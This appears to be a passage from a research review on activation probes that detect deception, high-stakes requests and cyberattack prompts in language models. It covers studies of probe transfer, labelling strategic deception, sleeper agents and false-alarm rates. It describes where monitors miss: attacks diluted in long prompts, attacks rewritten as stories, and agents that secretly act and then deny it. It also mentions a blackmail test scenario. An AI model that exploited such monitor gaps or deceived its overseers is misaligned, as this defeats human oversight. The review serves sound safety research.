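A different way of combining the token scores might fix the second error. The first is harder to fix, because a monitor that flags confessions penalises the behaviour its users want.

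### Three datasets that don't transfer

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found much worse transfer with Gemma 3 models of 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The study uses three datasets:

- instructed lies, in which a system prompt asks for an honest or a deliberately false answer to a factual question
- role-play, in which the model plays a character who has to deceive
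- belief contradictions, based on the MASK benchmark, in which the model's answer contradicts what it appears to believe

Kumar trained logistic-regression probes on the last token of each reply. The table shows their AUROCs for the 27-billion-parameter model.

| Trained on | Instructed lies | Role-play | Belief contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
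| Belief contradictions | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.00 |

Every probe is nearly perfect on its own dataset, but most score near or below chance on the others. Kumar concludes that different kinds of deception occupy increasingly separate regions of activation space as models grow. However, unrelated directions would give AUROCs near 0.5, and one probe scores 0.147 on belief contradictions, which means it usually ranks them below honest responses. This suggests that the probe detects a property that accompanies lying in one dataset and honesty in the other.

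One possibility is that the probes learned tone. In Kumar's examples, Gemma is chatty and enthusiastic when it lies, with openings like "Absolutely!", and plainer when it answers honestly. If the honest replies in another dataset are more enthusiastic than the lies, a probe that has learned tone will rate the honest replies as more deceptive. The ranking also reverses with model size. The probe trained on role-play scored 0.854 on belief contradictions in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.222 in the largest one. An incidental difference between datasets would explain that reversal more easily than a representation of deception would.

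Differences in the two studies' training pairs may explain much of their disagreement. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the same words in both members of a pair, so tone and length cancelled out. Kumar's models wrote their own answers, so the members of a pair could differ in more than honesty. The studies also used different models and probed different tokens.

Kumar tested whether the choice of layer caused the failures by retraining each probe at the layer that worked best for the target dataset. This didn't help in the largest model, where the average transfer score fell from 0.602 to 0.574. However, the six transfer scores in the table above average 0.418, not 0.602, and this discrepancy makes the result less conclusive. In a separate test, removing everything correlated with entropy lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004 on any dataset, so the probes aren't simply detecting uncertainty.

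The study also claims to reject the idea that deception corresponds to a single direction, because a probe using only the first principal component scored between 0.61 and 0.80 on instructed lies. But that component is the direction of greatest variance, which isn't necessarily the best one for detecting lies. An ordinary logistic-regression probe also uses a single direction, and it reached at least 0.998 on the same dataset. The failed transfers are better evidence against a universal direction, although a probe trained on all three datasets together might still find one.

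### When the lie fails

Between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" answers in Kumar's instructed dataset contained the correct answer, because the model failed to lie or didn't try. Kumar kept these answers and scored them separately. In the largest model, the AUROC was 1.000 for successful lies and 0.998 for failed ones. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the values were 0.998 and 0.999, respectively.

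A probe that detected false answers would treat a failed lie much like an honest answer. If 40% of the lies had failed, its overall AUROC would be about 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Instead, the probes scored nearly 1.0 on both successful and failed lies. Both come after an instruction to lie, so the simplest explanation is that the probes detect the instruction. Alternatively, they might detect an intention to deceive that the instruction produces even when the model fails to carry it out. Kumar considers the first explanation more likely but can't rule out the second.

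The check for failed lies is crude because it only searches the reply for the expected answer. It counted a mention of "World War II" as a successful lie because the expected answer was "WWII", and it would count a lie such as "It isn't chlorophyll" as a failed one. But a detector of false answers could score 0.998 on the failed lies only if nearly all of them were successful lies that the check had misclassified.

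The early-layer results also suggest that the probes may be detecting the instruction to lie. AUROC exceeded 0.98 within the first fifth of the network in every model, which seems early for a plan to deceive but not for recognising an instruction. Kumar excluded the first 30% of layers when choosing the best one, but later layers can still carry information about the instruction.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used training pairs that leave the same ambiguity, since every reply is true and only the instruction differs. Their insider-trading tests help resolve it because those prompts contain no instruction to deceive. A probe that detected only such an instruction would have failed to separate the honest reports from the deceptive ones.

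### Training on more styles

Kumar also tested the probe for instructed lies on answers in eight styles, including pirate talk, slang and sarcasm. A typical system prompt combined "Deliberately give a false answer" with an instruction to write like a pirate. The probe's average AUROC was 0.652, 0.759, 0.609 and 0.485 for the four models in order of size. Kumar suggests that larger models follow the style instructions more faithfully and so overwrite the cues the probe relies on.

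Kumar then added examples in four of the styles to the training data and tested the new probes on the other four. The probes' average AUROC was 0.979 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 in the largest one. Kumar concludes that the fragility comes from narrow training data and that style and deception are no more mixed up in large models than in small ones.

The improvement in the largest model is smaller than the two averages suggest, because Kumar chose a new layer for this experiment.

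| Probe, 27-billion-parameter model | Average AUROC on the four held-out styles |
|---|---|
| Plain training data, original layer 27 | 0.485 |
| Plain training data, new layer 34 | 0.921 |
| Training data with four added styles, layer 34 | 0.983 |

Training on varied styles raised the AUROC by 0.062, but most of the recovery had already happened without it. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the AUROC of the probe trained on plain data also rose, from 0.78 to 0.92 on the same styles, so other details of the experiment may have changed too. Varied training helped most clearly with sarcasm, raising the AUROC in the largest model from 0.793 to 0.932.

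Even the 0.983 doesn't show that the probe detects lies. Every deceptive prompt in the test, whatever its style, contains an instruction to give a false answer, so a probe that only recognises such instructions would also score well. Varying the style rules out tone as the explanation, but not the instruction. Kumar says that separating lie detection from instruction detection would require examples of deception without any manipulation of the system prompt, which the study doesn't have. An attempt to build a sandbagging dataset also relied on instructions, and at most one usable example per model remained after filtering.

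### Lies nobody asked for

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares the two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each prompt gives the model a fact. The instructed prompts also tell it to answer honestly or deceptively, while the spontaneous prompts give it a reason to hide the fact. For example, a faulty guard on a factory press has injured a worker, and reporting this would bring heavy fines. A user then asks whether a guard failure caused an injury. GPT-4.1 mini judged which answers to the spontaneous prompts were deceptive.

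| Trained on | Tested on instructed | Tested on spontaneous |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous | 0.999 | 0.981 |

The probe trained on instructed deception gets 87% of the attainable gain over chance on spontaneous deception, and the reverse transfer is almost perfect. This is better than most of Kumar's results, and here the target really is uninstructed. But the 0.918 comes from the best combination of token positions Luikham found, so it is probably somewhat optimistic. The result also depends on the layer, since accuracy with a fixed threshold was exactly at chance at layers 20 and 25 and reached 87% at layer 35.

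Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe trained on it learns something more general. The noisier labels may also have made the probe less likely to rely on quirks of the dataset. Another explanation is that a probe trained on instructed data can succeed by recognising the instruction. The spontaneous data contains no such instruction, so a probe trained on it has to use something about the reply. Obeso and colleagues' hallucination probes showed a similar asymmetry between long and short answers.

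In a harder test, probes had to classify replies as fabrication (stating something false), omission (leaving out something relevant) or honesty. The probe trained on instructed replies correctly classified only 16% of the spontaneous fabrications and 39% of the spontaneous omissions. The probe trained on spontaneous replies transferred much better, correctly classifying 100% of the instructed fabrications and 92% of the instructed omissions.

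The instructed and spontaneous directions partly overlap. At layer 35, their cosine similarity was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with 0.011 for random directions. Random directions are a weak baseline because activations vary much more along some directions than others, so the directions for two unrelated contrasts can easily overlap.

Steering gives stronger evidence of a connection. Luikham took directions from the last token of the prompt and subtracted them while the model wrote. Subtracting the instructed direction turned 28 of 29 spontaneous fabrications (97%) into honest answers, and subtracting the spontaneous direction turned 25 (86%), though the sample is small. Random directions turned 35%, which suggests that some fabrications were easy to change.

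Adding the instructed direction raised the average fabrication score on spontaneous prompts from 6 to 85 out of 100. The direction therefore affects the model's behaviour, but it may do so by acting as a substitute for an instruction. Pushing activations towards "the prompt asks for honesty" could prevent a spontaneous lie even if the lie did not involve that direction.

These results come from one model and from scenarios that GPT-5 mini wrote. Luikham rated 120 replies by hand, and the judge's labels matched those ratings for 85% of the fabrications and 82% of the omissions. Some disagreements arose because the judge counted any missing detail as an omission, even if the user already had a sufficient answer.

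### What counts as strategic deception?

Better probes and more models won't show whether probes detect other lies if the labels are wrong. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that labels are the main bottleneck. They say researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, because that requires knowing what the model believes and wants. They also describe several other things that can be mistaken for it. Chughtai also co-wrote the Apollo Research study.

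Deceptive behaviour can be a conditioned response. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators, but it presumably has no theory about what they believe. A poker player who bluffs does have such a theory, and would act differently against an opponent who never folds. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may be more like the opossum. A single transcript can't show whether it is, so testing this requires changing the situation and seeing whether the behaviour adapts to what the other party believes.

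Role-play can also be mislabeled as lying. In one MASK prompt, the model is a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer reads like a scene from a novel, describing its posture and steady voice. MASK would label this a lie, but a novelist who writes a liar's dialogue isn't trying to fool the reader. Most of the Google models that Smith and colleagues tested rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than system prompts from real applications. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written the MASK prompts, its answer was often an AI safety researcher. They acknowledge that asking about realism may itself cause the models to express doubt.

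The insider-trading test has the same weakness, since the model plays a trading bot called Alpha with an elaborate backstory. Llama may be deceiving its manager, or it may be writing a story in which Alpha deceives a manager. This makes the 0.999 result harder to interpret, even though nobody told the model to lie.

Third, the prompt may have changed what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model. The answer "I am Qwen" looks like a lie, because Gemini normally gives its real name. But when they asked, "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?", Gemini usually kept the Qwen identity, whereas it almost always dropped the characters it was given in MASK prompts. A prompt telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect, which makes simple obedience a less likely explanation. The model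 may therefore be answering honestly from a false belief, in which case a probe that scores the answer as honest would be right.

If a benchmark labels role-play as deception, a probe can score well by detecting role-play, and a probe that detected only real attempts to deceive would score badly. Unlike random label noise, these errors affect whole datasets, so relabelling a sample under the same definition wouldn't reveal them.

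### Ways around the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds. They find all of them useful but none sufficient.

| Workaround | In its favour | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Detect statements that the model knows to be false | They are easier to produce, and no judgement about motives is needed | Trained reflexes, role-play and altered beliefs still cause doubt |
| Label by the model's written reasoning | An explicit plan to deceive is usually unambiguous | A probe may detect only plans that the model writes down, and future models may not write them down |
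| Fine-tune models to deceive | Researchers choose the belief or behaviour | They still have to show that the model holds the belief or deceives strategically |
| Study deception "in the wild" | An agent's actions can contradict its words | There are more alternative explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically there |
| Hope that probes generalise from simple cases | This has often worked in machine learning | Nobody can check without good examples of strategic deception |

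Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) use the first workaround in *Telling FIBS*. They target knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. They train mostly on statements that contradict something established earlier in the same transcript, so the label doesn't depend on which model is reading the text and they don't have to find out what each model believes.

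Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data, and most of them are artificial. About three quarters come from existing datasets with a follow-up question added, such as "Did you answer accurately?". Either answer may be honest or deceptive. Only the final answer determines the label, so a transcript in which the model lies and then admits it is labeled honest. If all four combinations are equally common, neither an earlier instruction to lie nor the word "Yes" predicts the label by itself. This removes the shortcut that probably helped Kumar's probes.

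The researchers trained probes on between about 3,000 and 152,980 of these transcripts and tested them on long transcripts of agents that used tools. Some of the agents had secretly worked on a task that the user hadn't requested. The researchers added a question about the hidden action and a denial, so that the transcript contained a false statement. In the three largest models, transfer kept improving up to the full training set, and the best AUROC was 0.987. Probes trained on many simple, artificial conversations can therefore work on much longer and more complicated transcripts.

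The experiment provides less evidence about the effect of variety, because every smaller training set drew equally from all 28 families and only the amount of data changed. Some of the probes were small neural networks that combine many tokens and layers, which makes the result hard to compare with those for linear probes. The agents with a hidden task had been instructed to carry it out, so the test doesn't establish that the probes transfer to spontaneous deception.

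Restricting the target to falsehoods also leaves out deception by true statements, as Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge. This could exclude a lot of deception. On Luikham's spontaneous prompts, Llama's answers averaged 50 out of 100 for omission and only 6 for fabrication. Someone who knows which follow-up question to ask can bring some of these cases within the target, because a model that denies having left anything out has then made a false statement.

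The definition of belief is partly a matter of convention. Hollinsworth and colleagues treat clear evidence in the transcript as enough to establish what the model believes, so a statement can count as a knowing falsehood even if it is true. They say their approach avoids many, but not all, of the problems that Smith and colleagues raise.

### Models trained to misbehave

Smith and colleagues were initially optimistic about fine-tuning models to lie, but came to doubt the approach. It seems to offer more control, since researchers can choose what the model lies about. But ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does, so the model may lie by reflex and not as part of a strategy. Their example is "sleeper agents", models that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024 to misbehave only when a trigger appears. Simple probes could detect these models' misbehaviour, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues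 report that a later study found such probes ineffective on a more realistic model that had learned from an imperfect reward signal.

Fine-tuning the model on documents that present a false claim as true doesn't avoid the difficulty either, because researchers still have to check that the model believes the claim. If they also train it to hide the belief, they can no longer check by asking it.

Narrow fine-tuning can also change a model's activations in ways unrelated to lying. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned for unusual properties, such as treating false claims as true, giving bad advice or hiding a secret word. It compared each model with its original version on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations. That average often revealed the training topic. For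 a model trained on false claims about baking, it corresponded to words like "culinary", and adding it to the activations made the model answer a request for a joke with text resembling a baking manual. A GPT-5 agent with access to these results identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

Such a trace is a serious confound if a dataset takes its lies from the fine-tuned model and its honest answers from the original, because a probe could then separate the classes perfectly by detecting which model produced the activations. If both classes come from the fine-tuned model, a constant trace leaves the AUROC unchanged, but it could still make a threshold set on the original model useless.

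According to the paper, the traces may be a form of overfitting, because all the training examples in a narrow dataset share a topic. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, but in some cases the model then learned the intended behaviour less well. A researcher who mixes in unrelated text to make a test case more realistic may therefore end up with a model that lies less reliably.

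## Do monitoring probes trained on synthetic conversations work on real ones?

Deception is hard to label even with the whole transcript. Other things a company might want to monitor are easier to label, because a reader can usually tell from the text whether a user needs urgent medical advice or wants help breaking into a server. Finding enough examples is harder, since such conversations are rare and often private. Researchers therefore ask a language model to write the training conversations and hope that the resulting probe works on real ones.

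### Writing high-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie and colleagues tried this for high-stakes interactions, in which a model's words or actions could have serious real-world consequences. When they simply asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the results relied too heavily on particular words. They then broke the job into steps:

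1. GPT-4o wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, for a given topic, type of user and type of harm. One pair sets a chemical plant's illegal discharges, which a teacher's class discovers, against a school composting project.
2. For each situation, GPT-4o wrote messages in English, French, German or Hindi, varying the tone, length and style.
3. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, along with its confidence. The researchers dropped messages with stakes of 4 to 7 or confidence below 8.
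4. They used a word-count classifier to find and remove messages in which words like "minor" or "trivial" gave the label away.

About 8,000 messages remained. Probes trained on messages of one tone, language or length worked well on the others. But GPT-4o had written all the messages, so the researchers also tested the probes on six outside datasets.

| Dataset | Content | Test examples |
|---|---|---|
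| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations with a chatbot | 2,984 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to provoke harmful replies | 1,513 |
| ToolACE | Records of a model using software tools | 734 |
| MT Samples | Medical transcriptions | 604 |
| Mental Health | Texts about mental health | 540 |
| MTS-Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 |

These six datasets are better called "outside" than "real", because ToolACE is synthetic and users don't type medical transcriptions to a chatbot. GPT-4o also labelled all six, and the researchers again discarded ambiguous cases and kept equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes examples.

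### How well the probe transferred

The main probe is an attention probe on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B. It learns one vector, v, that scores each token and another, q, that decides how much each token counts:

score = Σ_t a_t (v · h_t), with a_t = exp(q · h_t) / Σ_s exp(q · h_s)

The weights a_t add up to one, so the score is a weighted average over the conversation. The probe's AUROC averaged 0.916 across the six datasets. Similar probes on Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.913 and 0.887. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.929 when the researchers prompted it to classify the conversations itself, but that requires running the large model a second time on every conversation. The probe reuses activations the model has already computed, and it needs about a million times less computation than the medium-sized language models that match its accuracy.

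These are good results for a probe trained only on text written by GPT-4o, but they probably overstate how well it would rank ordinary traffic, which also includes conversations that GPT-4o would rate 4 to 7. The probe may also have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes, since GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data. However, McKenzie and colleagues labelled some examples by hand and found substantial agreement with GPT-4o's labels, in some cases higher than the agreement between two human annotators.

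The average also doesn't show that the attention probe did worse on the Mental Health data than every language-model classifier they tried. They don't know why. At a threshold that flags 1% of low-stakes examples, their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model. They conclude that neither would work as a standalone monitor where false alarms directly affect users.

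Some failures on handwritten prompts involve single words, such as "emergency" in a question about taking a food delivery through the emergency exit. A prompt that asked for a three-day Barcelona itinerary and then for instructions for harassing people in the street scored lower than the harmful request would have by itself, which is a more worrying failure for a monitor.

### Adding examples from the target

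Four of the six datasets had separate development examples. McKenzie and colleagues took a probe trained on synthetic messages and trained it for 20 more passes on a small number of these examples, half of them high-stakes. As few as 32 examples raised the average AUROC, and with more, the probe scored higher than the best prompted language model. Even with 256 examples, the probe trained first on synthetic data did better than one trained on those examples alone.

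If one conversation in 10,000 is positive, collecting 32 balanced examples requires searching about 160,000 conversations to find 16 positives. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied how to train probes with few positives, using spam and honesty detection. With one to ten positives, training on many negatives worked better on average than balancing the classes. Adding positives that a language model wrote from the real ones helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made the probe worse.

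### How many synthetic conversations does a probe need?

Generating thousands of conversations is cheap, but it may not be necessary. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations for three concepts:

- *High-stakes* is a property of the situation. Checkervarty reused four of McKenzie and colleagues' test datasets.
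- *Harmful* means that following the assistant's reply could hurt someone. Three of its four test sets pair one prompt with a harmful and a harmless reply.
- *Instruction* means that the reply does what the user asked. Its six test sets cover different failures, such as refusing a harmless question, contradicting a supplied document or answering the previous question again.

The 14 test sets contain 6,462 conversations. Four language models wrote the training data, either from a general description of the concept or from a detailed prompt that also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets. The table shows average AUROCs for Gemma-3-27B-Instruct when DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the training data from the detailed prompt.

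| Training conversations | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.651 | 0.585 |
| 30 | 0.882 | 0.850 | 0.653 |
| 80 | 0.913 | 0.888 | 0.724 |
| 170 | 0.934 | 0.908 | 0.801 |
| 350 | 0.926 | 0.903 | 0.899 |
| 590 | 0.928 | 0.907 | 0.932 |

The last row shows that this model represents instruction-following well enough for a probe trained on synthetic data to detect it. A researcher who stopped at 80 conversations would wrongly conclude that the model represents it poorly, or that synthetic data doesn't work for it. Probes of the same type trained on the test distributions themselves reached about 0.98 for all three concepts, so the model's activations contain the information in each case.

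Checkervarty fitted each curve with a formula that levels off and used it to estimate the half-gain size, the number of examples at which the probe has made half of its eventual improvement. The median was 22 for both high-stakes and harmful, and 164 for instruction. The concept and test set together explained 42% to 45% of the variance in the logarithm of the half-gain size. The writer, the probed model and the level of detail in the prompt together explained less than 10%. Individual estimates are rough, and for a third of the curves the 95% interval spans more than a factor of ten.

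### What coverage means

Instruction-following might need more data because each kind of failure is harder to learn, or because learning one kind doesn't help with the others. To find out which, Checkervarty compared three training sets for each kind of conversation: that kind alone, all kinds together, and all kinds except that one.

- R is the half-gain size of the mixed set divided by that of the set with only the target kind. If any kind can replace any other, R is 1. If none can, only one example in K helps in a set with K equally common kinds, and R is K.
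- G is the share of the mixed set's improvement that remains after removing the target kind.
- T is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the other kinds. It requires only a generated set with a tag for each kind, so a developer can calculate it before seeing any user traffic.

| Median | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, generated data | 1.2 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
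| R, real samples | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| G, generated data | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| G, real samples | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| T, generated data | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| T, real samples | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

The probe needed about the same amount of data to learn a single kind of example for every concept. The median number of generated examples needed to reach half the gain ranged from 7 to 11. The concepts differ mainly in coverage, which is how well examples of one kind prepare the probe for the others. Checkervarty estimates that coverage accounts for 79% of the gap between the instruction concept and the other two on generated data, and 66% on real samples.

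For instruction-following, a developer needs every kind of conversation and enough examples of each. At 590 conversations, describing the kinds in the prompt raised the average AUROC across the four writers from 0.71 to 0.84. For high-stakes, one kind nearly covers the rest. These results change the usual advice, which is to collect many kinds of conversation rather than many examples of each kind.

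Checkervarty suggests estimating R as 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T), which gives 1 for perfect transfer and K for transfer at chance. With six kinds and T = 0.80, the value from generated data, the estimate is 3, but the measured median was 5.3. With T = 0.59, the value from real conversations, the estimate is 5.1 and the measured value was 4.7. So generated data can rank the concepts correctly and still understate how many examples a probe needs. Transfer among conversations by the same writer also overstates transfer elsewhere. When Checkervarty tested the probes trained on one generated kind on the evaluation conversations, the median AUROC was 0.80 for high-stakes, 0.73 for harmful and 0.66 for instruction.

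Adding more synthetic data of the same kind as the test samples doesn't fully close that gap. Probes trained on real samples of the same kind levelled off at 0.99 to 1.00, while those trained on generated samples levelled off at 0.84 to 0.96, with the lowest score on instruction samples. The generated samples apparently lack something that the real ones have.

These results call for some caution. The "real samples" are development examples from the same sources as the test sets, and many of them are constructed. The unjustified refusals follow templates, and a language model rewrote some of the moral texts. The development set, which contains between 290 and 1,908 labelled conversations, also determined when to stop training the probes on generated data, so a developer with only 80 synthetic examples might do worse. Finally, the high-stakes test sets don't pair replies to a shared prompt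 as the instruction sets do, so some of the easy transfer between kinds of high-stakes conversation may come from shared words about danger.

### Why probes trained on short prompts fail on long ones

None of these training conversations resembles a prompt with several code repositories pasted into it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on 3,175 prompts, mainly short attacks and ordinary requests. They made long test prompts by surrounding short requests with related code, and the harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens.

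A probe that averages over tokens dilutes the signal from a short attack in a long prompt. An attack of 100 tokens makes up 10% of a 1,000-token prompt but about 0.01% of a 900,000-token one. Attention weighting helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. If each attack token gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary token (a difference of 5 in q · h), the attack has 94% of the total weight in the short prompt but only 1.6% in the long one, which has about 1,000 times as many ordinary tokens.

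Taking the highest-scoring token avoids dilution but makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If one ordinary token in a million scores above the threshold, and tokens are independent, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a harmless 1,000-token prompt and 59% for a harmless 900,000-token prompt.

The results show both problems. Each threshold comes from short validation prompts.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
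|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest token at test time | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Best design found by AlphaEvolve | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

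The rolling attention probe takes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest average as its score. Text outside a window can't dilute that window's average, and averaging reduces the influence of any one odd token. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions, tried about 2,500 probe designs and also arrived at some that take a maximum over tokens.

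The probe trained on long prompts had the lowest overall error, but training it cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts. The ordinary attention probe therefore failed because it lacked suitable training data, and a different way of combining tokens compensated for most of that.

### What the Gemini probes still missed

Kramár and colleagues chose the rolling attention probe for further experiments. It still missed 26% of attacks that develop over several turns, perhaps partly because the training data contains only 41 of them. It also missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text, missed 14% of the multi-turn attacks and 21% of the rewritten ones.

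The attention probe that uses the highest-scoring token missed only 3% and 4% of these attacks, but it flagged 70% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security and, as the table shows, 44% of long prompts. A low miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false alarm rate.

No single probe was best on every kind of prompt. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable probe design and varied training data. They found that passing the uncertain 8% of prompts to a language model gave a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars are wide. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini. The long test prompts were constructed by adding a compact request to related code, so they don't test attacks that a user spreads across a codebase.

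### Can a probe predict the next action?

Ideally, a monitor would raise an alarm before an agent does something harmful. This differs from recognising a dangerous request, because an agent in a tempting situation may still behave well. Fomin, David and LeVi (2026) reported three failed attempts to detect harmful actions in advance in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*.

In a test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model's reply began with prewritten unsafe text, and probes were trained on activations at the last token of that text to predict whether the model would continue in the same way. The prompt's domain could be decoded from the activations almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999). The best probe for future behaviour reached an AUROC of 0.801, but its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than that of always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained on one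 domain and tested on another showed no gain in five of the six combinations.

A probe can reach such an AUROC without any information about the coming action beyond the domain. Suppose that the model continues unsafely in 80% of prompts about one topic and 20% of prompts about another, and that the topics are equally common. A probe that recognises only the topic gets

0.8 × 0.8 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.80

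The second term counts comparisons within one topic, which are ties. This probe is useless within a single topic, and its scores wouldn't transfer to a third topic. The real probes may have learned more than this, but one would expect such poor transfer if they relied heavily on the domain.

In another test, a direction separated a fine-tuned Qwen model from its original version with an AUROC of 1.000. However, its score never crossed the threshold in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe text. The direction apparently detected the fine-tuning rather than the unsafe behaviour.

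The last test used directions for emotions in Gemma-3-27B-Instruct, in a scenario where the model can resort to blackmail. The directions had sensible meanings, but because the model processes text from left to right, two prompts with the same opening produced indistinguishable activations until the first word that differed. A probe applied to the shared opening therefore can't predict a difference in behaviour that depends on later text. Steering with the emotion directions also looked less distinctive when Fomin and colleagues compared it with steering along directions for cats, weather and sports.

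These results cover three models and a few scenarios, so they don't rule out a probe that predicts actions. Based on them, a reasonable minimum test for such a probe is whether it can predict different outcomes within the same domain, and then do so in a domain it wasn't trained on.

### One harmful conversation in 10,000

Even a probe that transfers well can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful conversations and flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million conversations with one harmful case per 10,000, the counts are:

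| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 |

Precision, the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, is 90 / (90 + 9,999), or about 0.9%. A reviewer would read about 112 flagged conversations for each harmful one. On a balanced test set, the same monitor's precision would be 98.9%.

How rare the positive cases are depends on the concept being monitored. If one conversation in 20 is high-stakes, the 43% recall at a 1% false alarm rate that McKenzie and colleagues report gives a precision of 69%, which is usable. The share may be far lower for attempted cyberattacks, which would reduce precision.

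To reach 50% precision when one conversation in 10,000 is a real case, the example monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.009%, or one in 11,000. Most test sets are too small to show that a probe meets this target. The largest in McKenzie and colleagues' study has 1,492 low-stakes examples, and even if a probe flagged none of them, its actual rate could be as high as 0.2%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.009% would take about 33,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms.

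A second check is usually more practical. Suppose a language model reads every conversation the probe flags, and also catches 90% of harmful cases and flags 1% of harmless ones. Then 81 harmful and about 100 harmless conversations remain, which raises precision to 45%, and the language model has to read only about 1% of the traffic. This assumes that the two make independent mistakes. Some mistakes will overlap, since both can wrongly flag a harmless question full of alarming words. Even so, McKenzie and colleagues found that combining probes and language models usually improved on the probe alone.

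### Why the threshold has to change

AUROC can stay exactly the same on real data while the threshold stops working. Suppose that harmless synthetic conversations score 0 on average and harmful ones 3, with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.5 catches 93% of the harmful conversations and flags 7% of the harmless ones. On real conversations, the length or style of the text might move every score by the same amount:

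| Shift in all scores | AUROC | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.98 | 69% | 0.6% |
| 0 | 0.98 | 93% | 7% |
| +1 | 0.98 | 99% | 31% |

McKenzie and colleagues' probes mostly gave lower probabilities of high stakes on the outside datasets than GPT-4o's ratings implied, as they would after a shift to the left. The size of the error differed between datasets, so the same correction wouldn't have worked for all of them.

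Balanced training data creates a separate problem, even if the scores don't shift. A logistic-regression probe trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations outputs probabilities that apply when half of all conversations are harmful. An output of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. If only one in 10,000 conversations is harmful, multiplying those odds by 1/9,999 gives a probability of about 1%. Subtracting ln 9,999, or about 9.2, from the constant b in the probe's score makes the same correction. This doesn't change the AUROC, but without it, someone who reads 0.99 as near-certainty would be badly misled.

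A monitor may still need to flag conversations that are probably harmless, depending on how bad a missed attack is compared with a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by giving the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the miss rate on attacks. These weights apply to rates, and harmless prompts are far more common than attacks, so a single missed attack can still count for more than a single false alarm. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, one missed attack would count as much as about 1,000 false alarms.

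A probe also needs to be checked again when the model changes. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) built probes that can move between models. They found that such a probe can fail on a new model even when the monitored property is still easy to read there. When this happens, the probe's ranking is wrong, so a new threshold won't fix it.

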